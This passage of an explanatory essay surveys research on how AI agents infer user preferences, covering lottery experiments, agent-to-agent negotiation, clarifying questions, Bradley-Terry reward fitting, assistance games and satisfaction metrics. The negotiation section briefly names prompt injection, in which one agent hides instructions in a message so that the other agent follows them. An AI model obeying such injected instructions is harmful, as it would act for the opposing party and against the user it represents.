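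Choices beat prompts for 46% of subjects, prompts beat choices for 28%, and the rest tied. The advantage of choices was largest among people who depart from expected utility in a way that the economist Maurice Allais made famous in 1953. Suppose you can have $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $40, and you take the $30. Now divide both chances by four, so that you choose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. Many people switch to the $40. (The odds are from the experiment and the prizes are invented.) If we set the utility of winning nothing at zero, taking the sure $30 means that

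$$u(30) > 0.8\,u(40) \quad\text{and therefore}\quad 0.25\,u(30) > 0.2\,u(40)$$

so someone who maximises expected utility would not switch.

Across the 13 pairs, each subject had four chances to show a reversal of this general kind. Among people who showed none, prompts and choices worked about equally well. Each reversal was associated with a match rate 4.1 points lower for the prompt and 2.6 points lower for the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that such preferences have more parts to describe. Someone who takes sure things but gambles when nothing is sure would need to describe two rules and when to switch between them, but might write only "play it safe".

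Subjects could not reliably tell which agent would match them better. Leaving out ties, 56% delegated to the agent that went on to do so, which is not distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance ($p = 0.133$). Subjects did follow their expectations, and 82% picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. But those who chose the prompt-based agent thought it was ahead when on average it was behind, and those who chose the agent with their past choices greatly overestimated its lead. With only 13 questions, one lucky guess can decide which agent scores higher, so even a person with perfect insight would sometimes have picked the lower-scoring one. A builder shouldn't treat a user's preference for one method as evidence that the method works for them, though the result doesn't prove that people have no idea which agent suits them.

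These findings all concern lotteries with stated odds and prizes. The design also favored past choices as evidence, since two of the 13 new pairs repeated earlier ones at ten times the stakes and five were slight variations on earlier ones. An order history rarely resembles the next decision that closely, and the less it does, the more useful a written instruction might be.

### Writing instructions for an agent that bargains

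A clumsy prompt did little damage in the lottery experiment, but it can do more when the agent faces an opponent. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write two prompts, one for the buyer's side and one for the seller's, for agents that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents were dividing $4,000. If they failed to agree, neither side got any of it. Participants earned more when their agents took a larger share, and they could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their prompts.

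The results depended heavily on who had written the prompt, even though everyone had the same goal and differences in taste should not have affected them. Imas and colleagues report that measured characteristics of the writers explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes, while the content of the prompts, encoded as embeddings, explained 63%. Bronevetsky (2026), in notes on a talk Imas gave about the study, puts the share predictable from the individual at 73%. These figures overlap and don't add up to a total. The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) uses the term *machine fluency* for the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues your objective. Outcomes varied more, if anything, when agents negotiated than when people negotiated for themselves.

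The participants in this study all wanted money but differed in how well they could get an agent to pursue it, so a user who writes a poor instruction may still have clear preferences. Before starting, participants saw examples of good and bad prompts. According to Bronevetsky, the bad ones set rigid limits such as a maximum price, while the good ones described a strategy and an overall aim. Instructing an agent well also takes some knowledge of AI. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international competition in which people designed prompts for negotiating agents, and MIT Sloan reports that tactics specific to AI could be highly effective there. Few people buying a used car would think to guard against one of these tactics, prompt injection, in which one agent slips instructions into a message so that the other follows them.

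An interview leaves the user with less to write. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they would sell, what they might buy and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions, and the agents then traded real belongings on an office marketplace without consulting anyone. Asking for hard bargaining made no statistically significant difference to sales or prices, once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. The choice of model did affect prices. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more as a seller than the smaller Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one run that mixed the two models and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with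 Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

Imas and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with prompts mattering a great deal and better models making little difference. The interviews may explain part of this, because Anthropic's employees answered questions while Imas and colleagues' participants had to write a whole strategy, which depended more on their skill at prompting. Telling an agent to be tough also affects its manner more than its plan. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* supports Anthropic's finding on the value of a better model, reporting that buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2% more in retail negotiations. Project Deal was a pilot that Anthropic ran on its own product with its own staff, so I would not put much weight on its exact figures.

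Short interviews also miss relevant facts. One agent knew its user's taste well but didn't know what he owned, so it bought him the same snowboard he already had.

### Questions that users cannot answer

Skilled users get around the limits of a single prompt by going back and forth with the AI. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found that fluent users negotiate with the AI and refine what it gives them, and it predicts that users who don't do this will have less success. Clarifying questions ought to give those users the same benefit, since the agent starts the exchange, but only if they have answers to the questions.

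Saracay and colleagues' CoPref, a model of how people form preferences during a conversation, uses a distinction that economists developed in the early 1970s. It sorts the features of a product by what a person needs before they can form a preference about them:

- *Search* features need nothing more than a question. Most people can tell an agent their size.
- *Experience* features need examples. A shopper may not be able to describe the collar they want but will recognise it in a picture.
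- *Credence* features need an explanation. Hardly anyone can choose between viscose and lyocell, two fabrics, without first learning how they differ.

In CoPref a user begins with a small set of preferences, $S_1$, out of all those that the ideal item would satisfy. After each message from the agent, the set grows:

$$S_{t+1} = S_t \cup \{\text{features that the agent raised in a way that suits their type}\}$$

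A question adds only search features to the set, while an example can also add experience features and an explanation can also add credence features. When the agent makes its recommendations, the user can judge them only by the features in the set. If the set doesn't include the width of the boot, the user may pass over the pair that fits.

Saracay and colleagues tested the idea by asking 25 volunteers about ten features of a sweater. For each feature, a volunteer could answer, ask for examples, ask for an explanation or say "I don't care". Every volunteer asked for help at least once. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everybody, so a builder can't make one list of what to ask and what to explain. The sample was small and young. The study also treated any typed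 answer as a preference, though some volunteers may have typed something just to finish the form.

### A conversation about a dress

One of Saracay and colleagues' simulated conversations shows how a reasonable question fails. A shopper asks GPT-5.2 for a simple A-line dress, "nothing too fussy", with no hood or pockets. The dress that would suit them is black cotton with a frilled collar, puff sleeves and a gathered waist, and costs less than $40. The simulation specifies these preferences, but the agent isn't given them, and the shopper is aware of only a few at first.

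GPT-5.2 asks eight questions before looking at the catalogue. The shopper can say that the dress is for everyday wear and should be plain black. The agent also asks whether they prefer a structured fabric such as cotton poplin, a drapey one such as viscose, or a dressier one such as crepe. The shopper doesn't know how these differ or why it matters, so they ask for an explanation. The agent has used a turn without learning which fabric they prefer. It then explains how each fabric looks and wears, and the shopper chooses cotton.

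The shopper has no budget in mind either, so GPT-5.2 asks about price several times without making progress. It uses all 20 of the questions it is allowed, including some about pockets, which the shopper had ruled out in the first message. It also asks whether "nothing too fussy" rules out ruffles altogether, and a firm yes would have eliminated the right dress.

It shows the shopper six dresses only after that. The shopper immediately replies that the prices are fine, but none of the dresses has a proper collar, and one is stretchy, which the shopper has "just realized" matters. A second search finds a black cotton dress with a frilled collar for $33.88, just before the conversation reaches its turn limit. With the same shopper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explains the fabrics but never shows a dress, and it ends the conversation after four turns without finding the right one.

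An agent's explanation might change what a user asks for, a risk this simulation can't show. Sonnet's explanation recommended cotton or a stretch fabric for everyday wear, and the simulated shopper then asked for cotton, which it would have preferred whatever Sonnet recommended. A real shopper might ask for cotton because of the recommendation, and the agent would record that preference as the shopper's own taste.

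### CoShop

CoShop, the benchmark that Saracay and colleagues built around CoPref, allows five turns of conversation, compared with ten in the dress conversation. Its 300 simulated users, 100 each for clothes, films and books, are each modelled on a real person's purchases or ratings. The target is the last item the person bought or rated highly. After the conversation, the agent searches a catalogue of tens of thousands of items and recommends five to the user, who picks one. Both succeed if that item is the target.

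Of the five models, GPT-5.2 scored highest on clothes, at 56%, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored highest on films, at 46%, and books, at 20%. Drawing out users' preferences was a bigger obstacle than searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received the user's full preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to draw them out. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with users who could answer any question, but 27.7% with users who needed examples or explanations for some features.

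The models asked plenty of questions and showed items, but none volunteered explanations. GPT-5.2 also tended to stop early, ending 37% of its conversations after two turns, and it used a fifth of its questions to confirm things users had already made clear. As a crude fix, Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of items with complete ones, so that users saw features they hadn't thought about. The model's accuracy rose from 36% to 46%.

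Giving agents the user's purchase or rating history lowered the scores of both models that Saracay and colleagues tried this with, on clothes, films and books alike. GPT-4.1 mini fell from 46% to 24% on films. Both models also drew out fewer of the user's preferences in conversation, which may partly explain the lower scores. The contrast with Ellis and Huang's results may reflect how different the tasks are. A person's attitude to risk carries over from one lottery to the next, but their last 40 purchases from H&M may reveal little about which of 37,570 items they want today.

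CoShop probably exaggerates how often questions fail. Its designers inferred what each user can answer from what that person tends to buy. The simulated version of a shopper can state a preference about collars if the shopper buys collared dresses more often than the catalogue average would predict, but has to see examples first if the shopper buys them at about the average rate. By this rule, only 14 of the 100 clothes shoppers can name a price limit when asked, and all 100 readers need an explanation before they can have a preference about a book's author. Simulated shoppers can also behave like people in some ways and not others. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated customers of a different design took about as many turns as human customers but chose different products. The companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

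Some evidence suggests that training with simulated users helps agents serve real ones. Saracay and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Kim and colleagues trained agents on synthetic tasks with simulated users whose preferences form a hierarchy. Real users were more satisfied with the resulting agents.

### Choosing a procedure

The right place to start depends mainly on how well the user knows the options and how closely the new decision resembles old ones.

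| Situation | Start with | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, repeated decisions | Past choices, including some close calls | The user starts undoing the agent's decisions after a change in their life |
| Firm limits, such as an allergy or a deadline | A written instruction | The agent follows the wording and the user still complains |
| The user knows what they want but left something out | One or two questions | The user answers "I'm not sure" or repeats themselves |
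| An unfamiliar product or service | Examples and explanations, then questions | The user wants whatever the agent showed first |

Firm limits are best stated in writing because an agent can rarely infer them from a user's choices. Someone who has never bought peanuts may be allergic or may just prefer cashews, and their order history would look the same either way.

When an agent asks questions, it should offer the four replies from the sweater study: an answer, a request for examples, a request for an explanation, and "I don't care". Without them, people who don't know and people who don't mind tend to give the same vague reply. The agent should look through the catalogue before asking anything and drop any question the user has already answered. If it teaches the user about the options, it should keep a record of what it showed and recommended, so someone can check later whether the user's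 taste followed the agent's suggestions.

For important decisions, it makes sense to combine methods. The agent can collect a few choices, mostly between closely matched options, write a description of the person from them and ask the person to correct it. In the lottery experiment, using a description of this kind instead of the raw choices lowered accuracy by about one point, but a person can read the description.

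The builder also has to specify which evidence the agent should follow when the two kinds conflict. In Ellis and Huang's data, the agent with the prompt and the agent with the choices disagreed on about a quarter of the questions. When a single agent had both, Claude followed the prompt in 67% of those cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. If the builder sets no rule, the result depends on which model they use.

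## Fitting a utility function to a person's choices

An agent with a record of a traveller's past bookings still has to choose between flights the traveller has never seen. Suppose flight A costs $420 and has a 1-hour layover, while flight B costs $300 and has a 7-hour layover. To apply the past bookings to this choice, the agent needs a rule that scores any flight and a way to infer that rule from the bookings.

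### From scores to probabilities

People do not always choose the same way twice, so a higher score can only make a choice more likely. Economists express this with the *random utility model*, which splits a person's utility for an option into a stable part and a part that varies from one occasion to the next:

$$U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $U_i$ is the utility of option $i$ at the moment of choice, and $V_i$ is the stable part, which the builder tries to model. $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else, such as the person's mood or a feature that nobody recorded. The person picks the option with the highest $U$. Because the builder cannot observe $\varepsilon$, they can only predict the probability of each choice.

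The formula for that probability depends on how $\varepsilon$ varies. If it follows a slightly lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, independently for each option, the result is the logistic formula. AI researchers usually call it the *Bradley-Terry model*, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A}+e^{V_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A-V_B)}}$$

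$P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that the person chooses A over B, and $e$ is about 2.718. This probability is 50% when the two scores are equal, 73% when A's score is 1 higher, and 95% when it is 3 higher.

Let the traveller's utility be minus the price in hundreds of dollars, minus 0.3 for each hour of layover:

$$V_A = -4.2 - 0.3 \times 1 = -4.5 \qquad\qquad V_B = -3.0 - 0.3 \times 7 = -5.1$$

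The gap is 0.6, so the traveller chooses A with a probability of about 0.65. An hour of layover lowers utility by 0.3, and so does spending $30, so saving an hour is worth $30 to this traveller. If it were worth only $15, the scores would be −4.35 for A and −4.05 for B, and the probability of choosing A would fall to about 0.43. The ranking changes at $20 an hour, because A costs $120 more and saves six hours.

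As with any utility function, adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single score is therefore not a probability. But multiplying the scores does change the predictions. If we double both weights, an hour is still worth $30, but the probability of A rises from 0.65 to 0.77. The overall size of the weights therefore reflects how consistently the person chooses. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalising AI models, separates this consistency from the person's trade-offs by dividing the gap between scores by a *temperature*, which is higher for people whose choices vary more.

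### Estimating the weights

In practice the builder has the choices and needs to find the weights. The standard method is *maximum likelihood*, which looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A program does this by minimising

$$L(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(w \cdot (x_i^{+} - x_i^{-})\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $x_i^{+}$ lists the features of the option the person chose in comparison $i$ (here its price and layover), and $x_i^{-}$ lists those of the option they rejected. The program multiplies each difference by its weight in $w$ and adds the results to get the gap in utility. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns that gap into a probability. The program starts from a guess and adjusts the weights until $L$ stops falling.

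Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to an hour being worth $30 to the traveller and 0.5 to it being worth $15. It then finds that the traveller once chose a fare just like A over one just like B. That choice had a probability of 0.65 if an hour is worth $30 and 0.43 if it is worth $15. By Bayes' rule, the agent should now give $30 a probability of $0.65/(0.65+0.43)$, or about 0.6. Seven such choices in a row would raise this probability to 95%.

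Some records don't determine the weights, however long they are. If every past booking let the traveller avoid an hour's wait for $10, and the traveller always paid, the agent can infer only that an hour is probably worth more than $10. If the record is perfectly consistent, with the traveller always taking the shorter layover whatever the price, a larger weight on layovers always fits slightly better, so the program never reaches a final value. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) deals with this by adding a penalty for large utilities.

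The logistic formula also has limits that more data won't fix. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, notes that the formula cannot represent a tie, assumes that preferences are transitive, reduces every quality to one number and ignores what else was on offer. Ignoring the other options matters when an agent chooses from a long list. If the airline adds a second flight identical to B, the three-option version of the formula lowers the probability of A from 0.65 to 0.48, although the traveller has no new reason to want a long layover.

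### When a question is worth asking

After that one booking, the agent gives $30 a probability of 0.6 and $15 a probability of 0.4. It could book a fare now or ask the traveller first.

| | An hour is worth $30 (0.6) | An hour is worth $15 (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book A at once | $60 better than B | $30 worse than B | $24 better than B |
| Ask, then book the better fare | $60 better than B | Same as B | $36 better than B |

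If the agent has to decide now, it should book A, which is worth $24 more than B on average. Learning the true value first raises that average to $36, so the answer is worth $12. The agent should ask only if the traveller would pay less than $12 to avoid the time and annoyance of being asked.

The question is worth $12 only if the traveller is sure to answer correctly, and people often can't say what an hour is worth to them. If the answer is wrong one time in five, the question is worth only $2.40. If it is wrong one time in four, the question is worth nothing, because the agent would do just as well by booking A regardless of the answer.

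A question can also resolve a lot of uncertainty and still be useless. Suppose the agent thinks an hour is equally likely to be worth $30 or $60 to the traveller. Asking which is right would give it one bit of information, but A is the better fare in both cases. An agent that chooses questions only by how much information they provide might ask anyway and waste the traveller's time.

The calculation changes again if the traveller can undo the booking. If the agent books A without asking, the traveller has to correct it 40% of the time, whereas asking first means they have to answer a question every time. So if tickets are refundable and the traveller checks them, booking first is better as long as making a correction is less than two and a half times as much trouble as answering a question. The agent should ask before booking the non-refundable ticket from Melbourne.

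### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now call an *assistance game*. Both players receive the reward that the human's preferences assign to the outcome, but only the human knows those preferences, represented by a parameter $\theta$. The robot therefore has a reason to ask and learn what the human wants, and the human has a reason to teach it. The designer doesn't need to program the robot separately to ask or learn.

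One of the paper's examples shows how teaching can change a person's choices. A woman wants paperclips, each worth $\theta$ to her, and staples, each worth $1-\theta$. She goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.52$, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips. A robot that assumes she is acting alone learns only that she prefers paperclips, so it makes 90 of them, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04 on her own items, but a robot that understands she is signaling a near-equal preference then makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her.

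Someone who knows that a shopping agent is learning from their purchases may likewise buy things partly to teach it, and a model that treats each purchase as an ordinary choice will misread their preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to behave this way.

The theory assumes that the human knows $\theta$, which is doubtful wherever people form their preferences while answering. Its solutions are also hard to compute. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that earlier work dealt with around ten possible goals or fewer, in tiny simulated worlds, and extends the method to a Minecraft building task with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. Chatbots add another difficulty because users express their goals in ordinary language. According to *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), language-model agents don't reliably track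 their uncertainty, and often settle on a confident guess early in a conversation and fail to recover from it.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, address this by having the agent do the fare calculation in words. Their system, REVOIR, generates several descriptions of what the user might want and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then predicts how the user would answer a possible question, estimates how much the answer would improve its next action, subtracts a penalty for asking, and compares the result with acting immediately.

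In a test on household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences. An agent trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, it often estimated that asking had no benefit when users could correct an answer afterwards with little effort. Ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often as they reasoned more. All the users were simulated. The builder also has to specify how much a question burdens the user, which for a real person probably depends on how busy they are and how many questions they have already answered.

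### Pooling many people into one model

A company that trains a chatbot rarely has enough comparisons from any one person to fit a detailed model, so it usually combines comparisons from many raters and fits a single reward model with the same loss. This model uses a neural network to score each response instead of a weighted list of features. The fitting ignores which rater made each comparison.

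Pooling customers' choices hides the differences between them. In the fares example, suppose 60% of an agent's customers value an hour at $30 and 40% value it at $15. Together they choose A over B about 56% of the time, which is what the formula predicts for a single traveller who values an hour at $24, although no customer values it at that amount. The agent would book A for all of them, and each customer in the 40% would lose $30. The percentages are the same as before, but here they describe differences between customers rather than doubt about one person. Asking a customer how much they value an hour would resolve that doubt, but a pooled model has nowhere to store the answer.

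When people disagree, no single policy can suit everyone. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, imagine a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. A chatbot that always gives the majority's answer disappoints 49% of users every time. If it instead gives each answer in proportion to how many users prefer it, it disappoints everyone about half the time.

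A minority can also lose when it has far more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps students apply to college in the US. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose low-income students make up 20% of customers, and the information is worth 50 to each of them and −1 to everyone else, who waste time reading it. (These numbers are invented.) The average benefit is $0.2 \times 50 - 0.8 \times 1 = 9.2$, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But a comparison records only which answer a person prefers, not how strongly, and 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the grant out.

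Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a pooled model ranks options by their *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another option from the set. They also prove that no method using only such comparisons can recover the average utility in every case. They add that weighing people's stakes would not always be better, because it can give the most extreme preferences the most influence. Because the raters are in effect voting, some can gain by misreporting what they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) explores whether people mislead a robot less when they have to live with the choices they make to influence it.

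A builder can at least find out where raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that output a range of likely scores for each response instead of a single score. They used a dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. In one version of the method, the response accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from the helpfulness ratings alone, 77% when it learned from the harmlessness ratings alone, and 53% when it learned from both. A drop like this shows that something missing from the data affects the ratings, but it doesn't show what.

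### Giving each user their own weights

Personalised reward models try to keep the benefits of pooling without treating everyone alike. Many of them give person $h$ a score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ of the form

$$r_h(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{h,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

The $K$ features $\phi_k$ are the same for everyone, and the model learns them from all the raters' data. The weight $w_{h,k}$ is how much person $h$ cares about feature $k$. The utility function has the same form as the traveller's, but its features come from a neural network and don't have names like "price". For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, which takes far fewer examples than training a whole model.

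Barreto and colleagues tested this on artificial raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length. With ten examples from a new rater, their model predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices. Two general-purpose language models, both now old, did no better than chance with the same examples. The test suited the method, though, because the artificial raters judged texts by adding up features, as the formula assumes.

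Real people are harder to predict. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) used conversations from PRISM, in which people rated chatbot responses, and kept 1,287 participants with about six conversations each. Their method starts every user from a set of weights chosen so that a few examples can adjust them quickly. Training also emphasizes users whom the model predicts badly. They compared this method with a single pooled model on choices that neither had trained on.

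| | Pooled model | Cai and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations (1,287 people) | 64.4% | 65.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (40 people) | 67.8% | 69.6% |

Even these small gains probably overstate the benefit of personalisation, because the best version of Cai and colleagues' model builds on a newer pretrained model than most of the methods they compared it with. With the older pretrained model, their method was 64.9% accurate on the conversations and 68.8% on the summaries. Some of the other personalised methods they tested beat the pooled model on the summaries, where each person supplied at least 50 comparisons, but none did on the conversations.

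The averages also hide users whose choices the model predicts badly. For the tenth of users with the worst results on the conversations, Cai and colleagues' model predicted only about 38% of choices correctly, worse than a coin toss. The test covered only about three conversations per person, so some users landed in that group by chance. But a builder who reports only the average won't find the users whose preferences the model actually got wrong.

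A model can stay just as easy to read when its weights are fitted to an individual. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), a reward model that combines a few readable components adapted to simulated users better than the less readable models tested, using 50 examples from each user.

### Attitudes to risk

The fare calculation treated both itineraries as certain, but a traveller with a 1-hour layover might miss the connection. Suppose an hour is worth $30 and the traveller has a 10% chance of missing the second flight and waiting 15 hours instead of one. The utility of A is then −8.7 if they miss the flight and −4.5 otherwise, so its expected utility is −4.92. That is still higher than B's −5.1, so someone who maximises expected utility would book A, but plenty of travellers would take B.

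*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) argues that agents need to model this difference between people. It describes two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value a meal at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as one at a mediocre restaurant. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant and are certain of getting one at the mediocre restaurant. Nate takes the chance, but Kate chooses the certain table. An assistant that knew only their ratings of the restaurants and their odds of getting a table would choose the same restaurant for both.

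One way to represent Kate is *risk-weighted expected utility*, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. For a gamble with two outcomes, it starts from the worse one and adds only part of the possible improvement:

$$REU = u_{\text{worse}} + r(p)\,(u_{\text{better}} - u_{\text{worse}})$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the better outcome and $r$ describes the person's attitude to risk. If $r(p) = p$, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have $r(p) = p^2$, which gives a 90% chance a weight of 0.81. Fare A then scores $-8.7 + 0.81 \times 4.2$, or about −5.3, and B becomes the better choice, even though the traveller's views on money and waiting haven't changed.

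Economists more often explain caution by the shape of the utility function, for example by assuming that each extra dollar matters less than the last. But no utility function can account for the reversals that Allais described, which also appeared among Ellis and Huang's subjects. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore prefer a separate term for risk. This adds another parameter to estimate, and they warn that hypothetical gambles don't predict what people actually do and that different ways of measuring risk attitudes give inconsistent results.

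It is also unclear whether an agent should copy its user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models. A *proxy agent* represents its user and takes the risks that the user would take. An *off-the-shelf tool* has an attitude to risk that its developer sets or limits, since the developer may share the blame for a reckless agent. They compare these models to human professions, where a personal assistant agrees on terms with a client, while a lawyer has to follow professional standards whatever the client prefers. Copying the user seems right when the agent books a tight connection, because the traveller bears nearly all of the consequences of missing it. It is harder to defend when the agent is investing money that the user's children depend on.

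### Telling preferences from mistakes

Kate's choice has other explanations. She may value reliability for its own sake, or she may have misjudged her chances of getting a table. Her choice that evening fits all of these explanations, but each calls for a different booking next time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem arises with anyone's choices.

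They divide a person into a reward function $R$, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. Behaviour is the result of the two together, $\pi = p(R)$, and behaviour is all that an observer can record. For any behaviour and any reward function whatsoever, some planner connects them. A traveller's bookings are therefore compatible with all of these accounts:

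- The traveller wanted every flight exactly as booked and has never made a mistake.
- The traveller wants nothing at all and books these flights out of habit.
- The traveller wants the opposite of every booking and fails every time.

The fare formula has the same gap. Suppose we reverse the signs of both weights, so that the traveller enjoys paying and waiting, and also reverse the formula, so that people tend to pick the option with the *lower* utility. The probability of A is still 0.65, and the two versions fit any set of bookings equally well. The formula gives sensible answers only because the builder assumed that people, more often than not, choose what they prefer.

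More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Scientists often break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation, so Armstrong and Mindermann also compare the accounts' simplicity, which they measure by the length of the shortest computer program that can express each one. The three absurd accounts need little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible account also has to specify the person's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd accounts are close to the simplest possible. They argue at length that the sensible account is more complex, but they don't prove it.

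Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, would be sufficient.

Builders already rely on one such assumption, that people's errors are random. It works well when it is roughly true, but when errors are systematic, more data makes the model worse. Suppose a traveller values an hour at $30 but uses a website that hides layovers, and so books fares like B over fares like A ten times in a row. An agent that began by treating $30 and $15 as equally likely would now give $30 a probability of less than 1%. *The Missing Coefficients* states formally that the fitted weights are the person's real weights only if the person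 chooses in the way the model assumes.

An agent can also ask the person which choices were mistakes. Answers are behaviour too, so interpreting them requires assuming that people are mostly sincere and know their own minds. That is easier to accept when the question is about a hidden layover than when it is about why they keep ordering pizza. Answers can also change with the order of the questions, so an agent should treat them as strong but not conclusive evidence. Asking can still correct an error that no analysis of the bookings would reveal. If an agent tells a traveller "You seem not to mind long layovers, based on ten bookings", the traveller can reply that they never knew about the layovers.

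## Using ratings and engagement as satisfaction scores

To fit a utility function, a builder needs to know what a person turned down as well as what they picked. Many products have no record of rejected options, because a chatbot normally gives one answer and a video app plays the next clip automatically. Their makers mostly rely on satisfaction scores instead, which can cover a single answer, a clip or a whole visit. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains why social media platforms need such narrow measures. The platforms want to keep people entertained so that they see more advertising, but that goal is too broad to determine which post to show a particular person next.

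### What each signal records

| Signal | What the developer counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Share of rated answers with a thumbs up | People may reward an answer for agreeing with them |
| Survey | Average reply to a question such as "Did you like this video?" | People who reply may differ from people who don't |
| Time spent | Seconds watched, or minutes per visit | People may stay because they still haven't found what they came for |
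| Return visits | Share of users who come back within a week | People may come back because the first answer didn't work |
| A language model's reading of a conversation | The model's estimate of how satisfied the user was | "Thanks, that's fine" may come from someone who has given up |

Time spent is the easiest of these measures to collect but one of the hardest to interpret. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports two surveys, with 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses, about content that looks interesting but turns out not to be. The minutes a person spends finding this out look the same in the log as minutes of enjoyment. Time spent can also understate satisfaction. Many newsletter readers skim the headlines and never click, as *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) points out, so a satisfied reader can leave no trace.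 Even a deliberate signal can be ambiguous. Meta has found that some users like a post and then ask to see less of that kind of content.

Return visits don't always mean that people are satisfied, though they seem closer to what matters because people tend to stop using things that disappoint them. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey Meta developed to ask people whether they intend to come back for similar content. The preprint presented the survey as a way to capture long-term satisfaction and retention, while the conference version referred only to whether a recommendation supports a future return to the platform. The narrower claim is better, because someone who opens a chatbot four times in an evening may love it or may still be trying to fix the same problem.

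### From a few answers to a score for everyone

Surveys ask about satisfaction directly, but few people answer them. Platforms therefore use the answers they do get to train a model that predicts everyone else's. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe how TikTok does this:

1. The app shows some users a short survey in their feed, asking whether they liked a video they have just watched. They can reply "I like it", "Neither like nor dislike it" or "I don't like it". Another survey asks whether a video is appropriate for TikTok.
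2. A neural network learns from the replies to predict how likely a given user is to pick each answer for a given video. It uses what TikTok knows about both.
3. The network then makes the same prediction for videos that nobody has surveyed the user about, even if that user has never answered a survey.
4. The ranking system adds these predictions to its other scores, such as the predicted chance of a like, and shows the 8 to 10 videos with the highest totals.

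The total for a video is

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i + \text{other scores}$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of survey answer $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight that TikTok puts on that answer, which would be negative for "I don't like it". Most of the "satisfaction" in this formula is therefore a guess about people who said nothing. The three most important features in TikTok's model were language, region and device, so the guess may be poor for someone whose taste is unusual for where they live.

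Meta has built a similar model for Facebook Reels, its short videos. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), Meta asks randomly chosen viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests on a five-point scale. Choosing viewers at random removes one source of bias, but the results can still be biased because viewers decide whether to answer.

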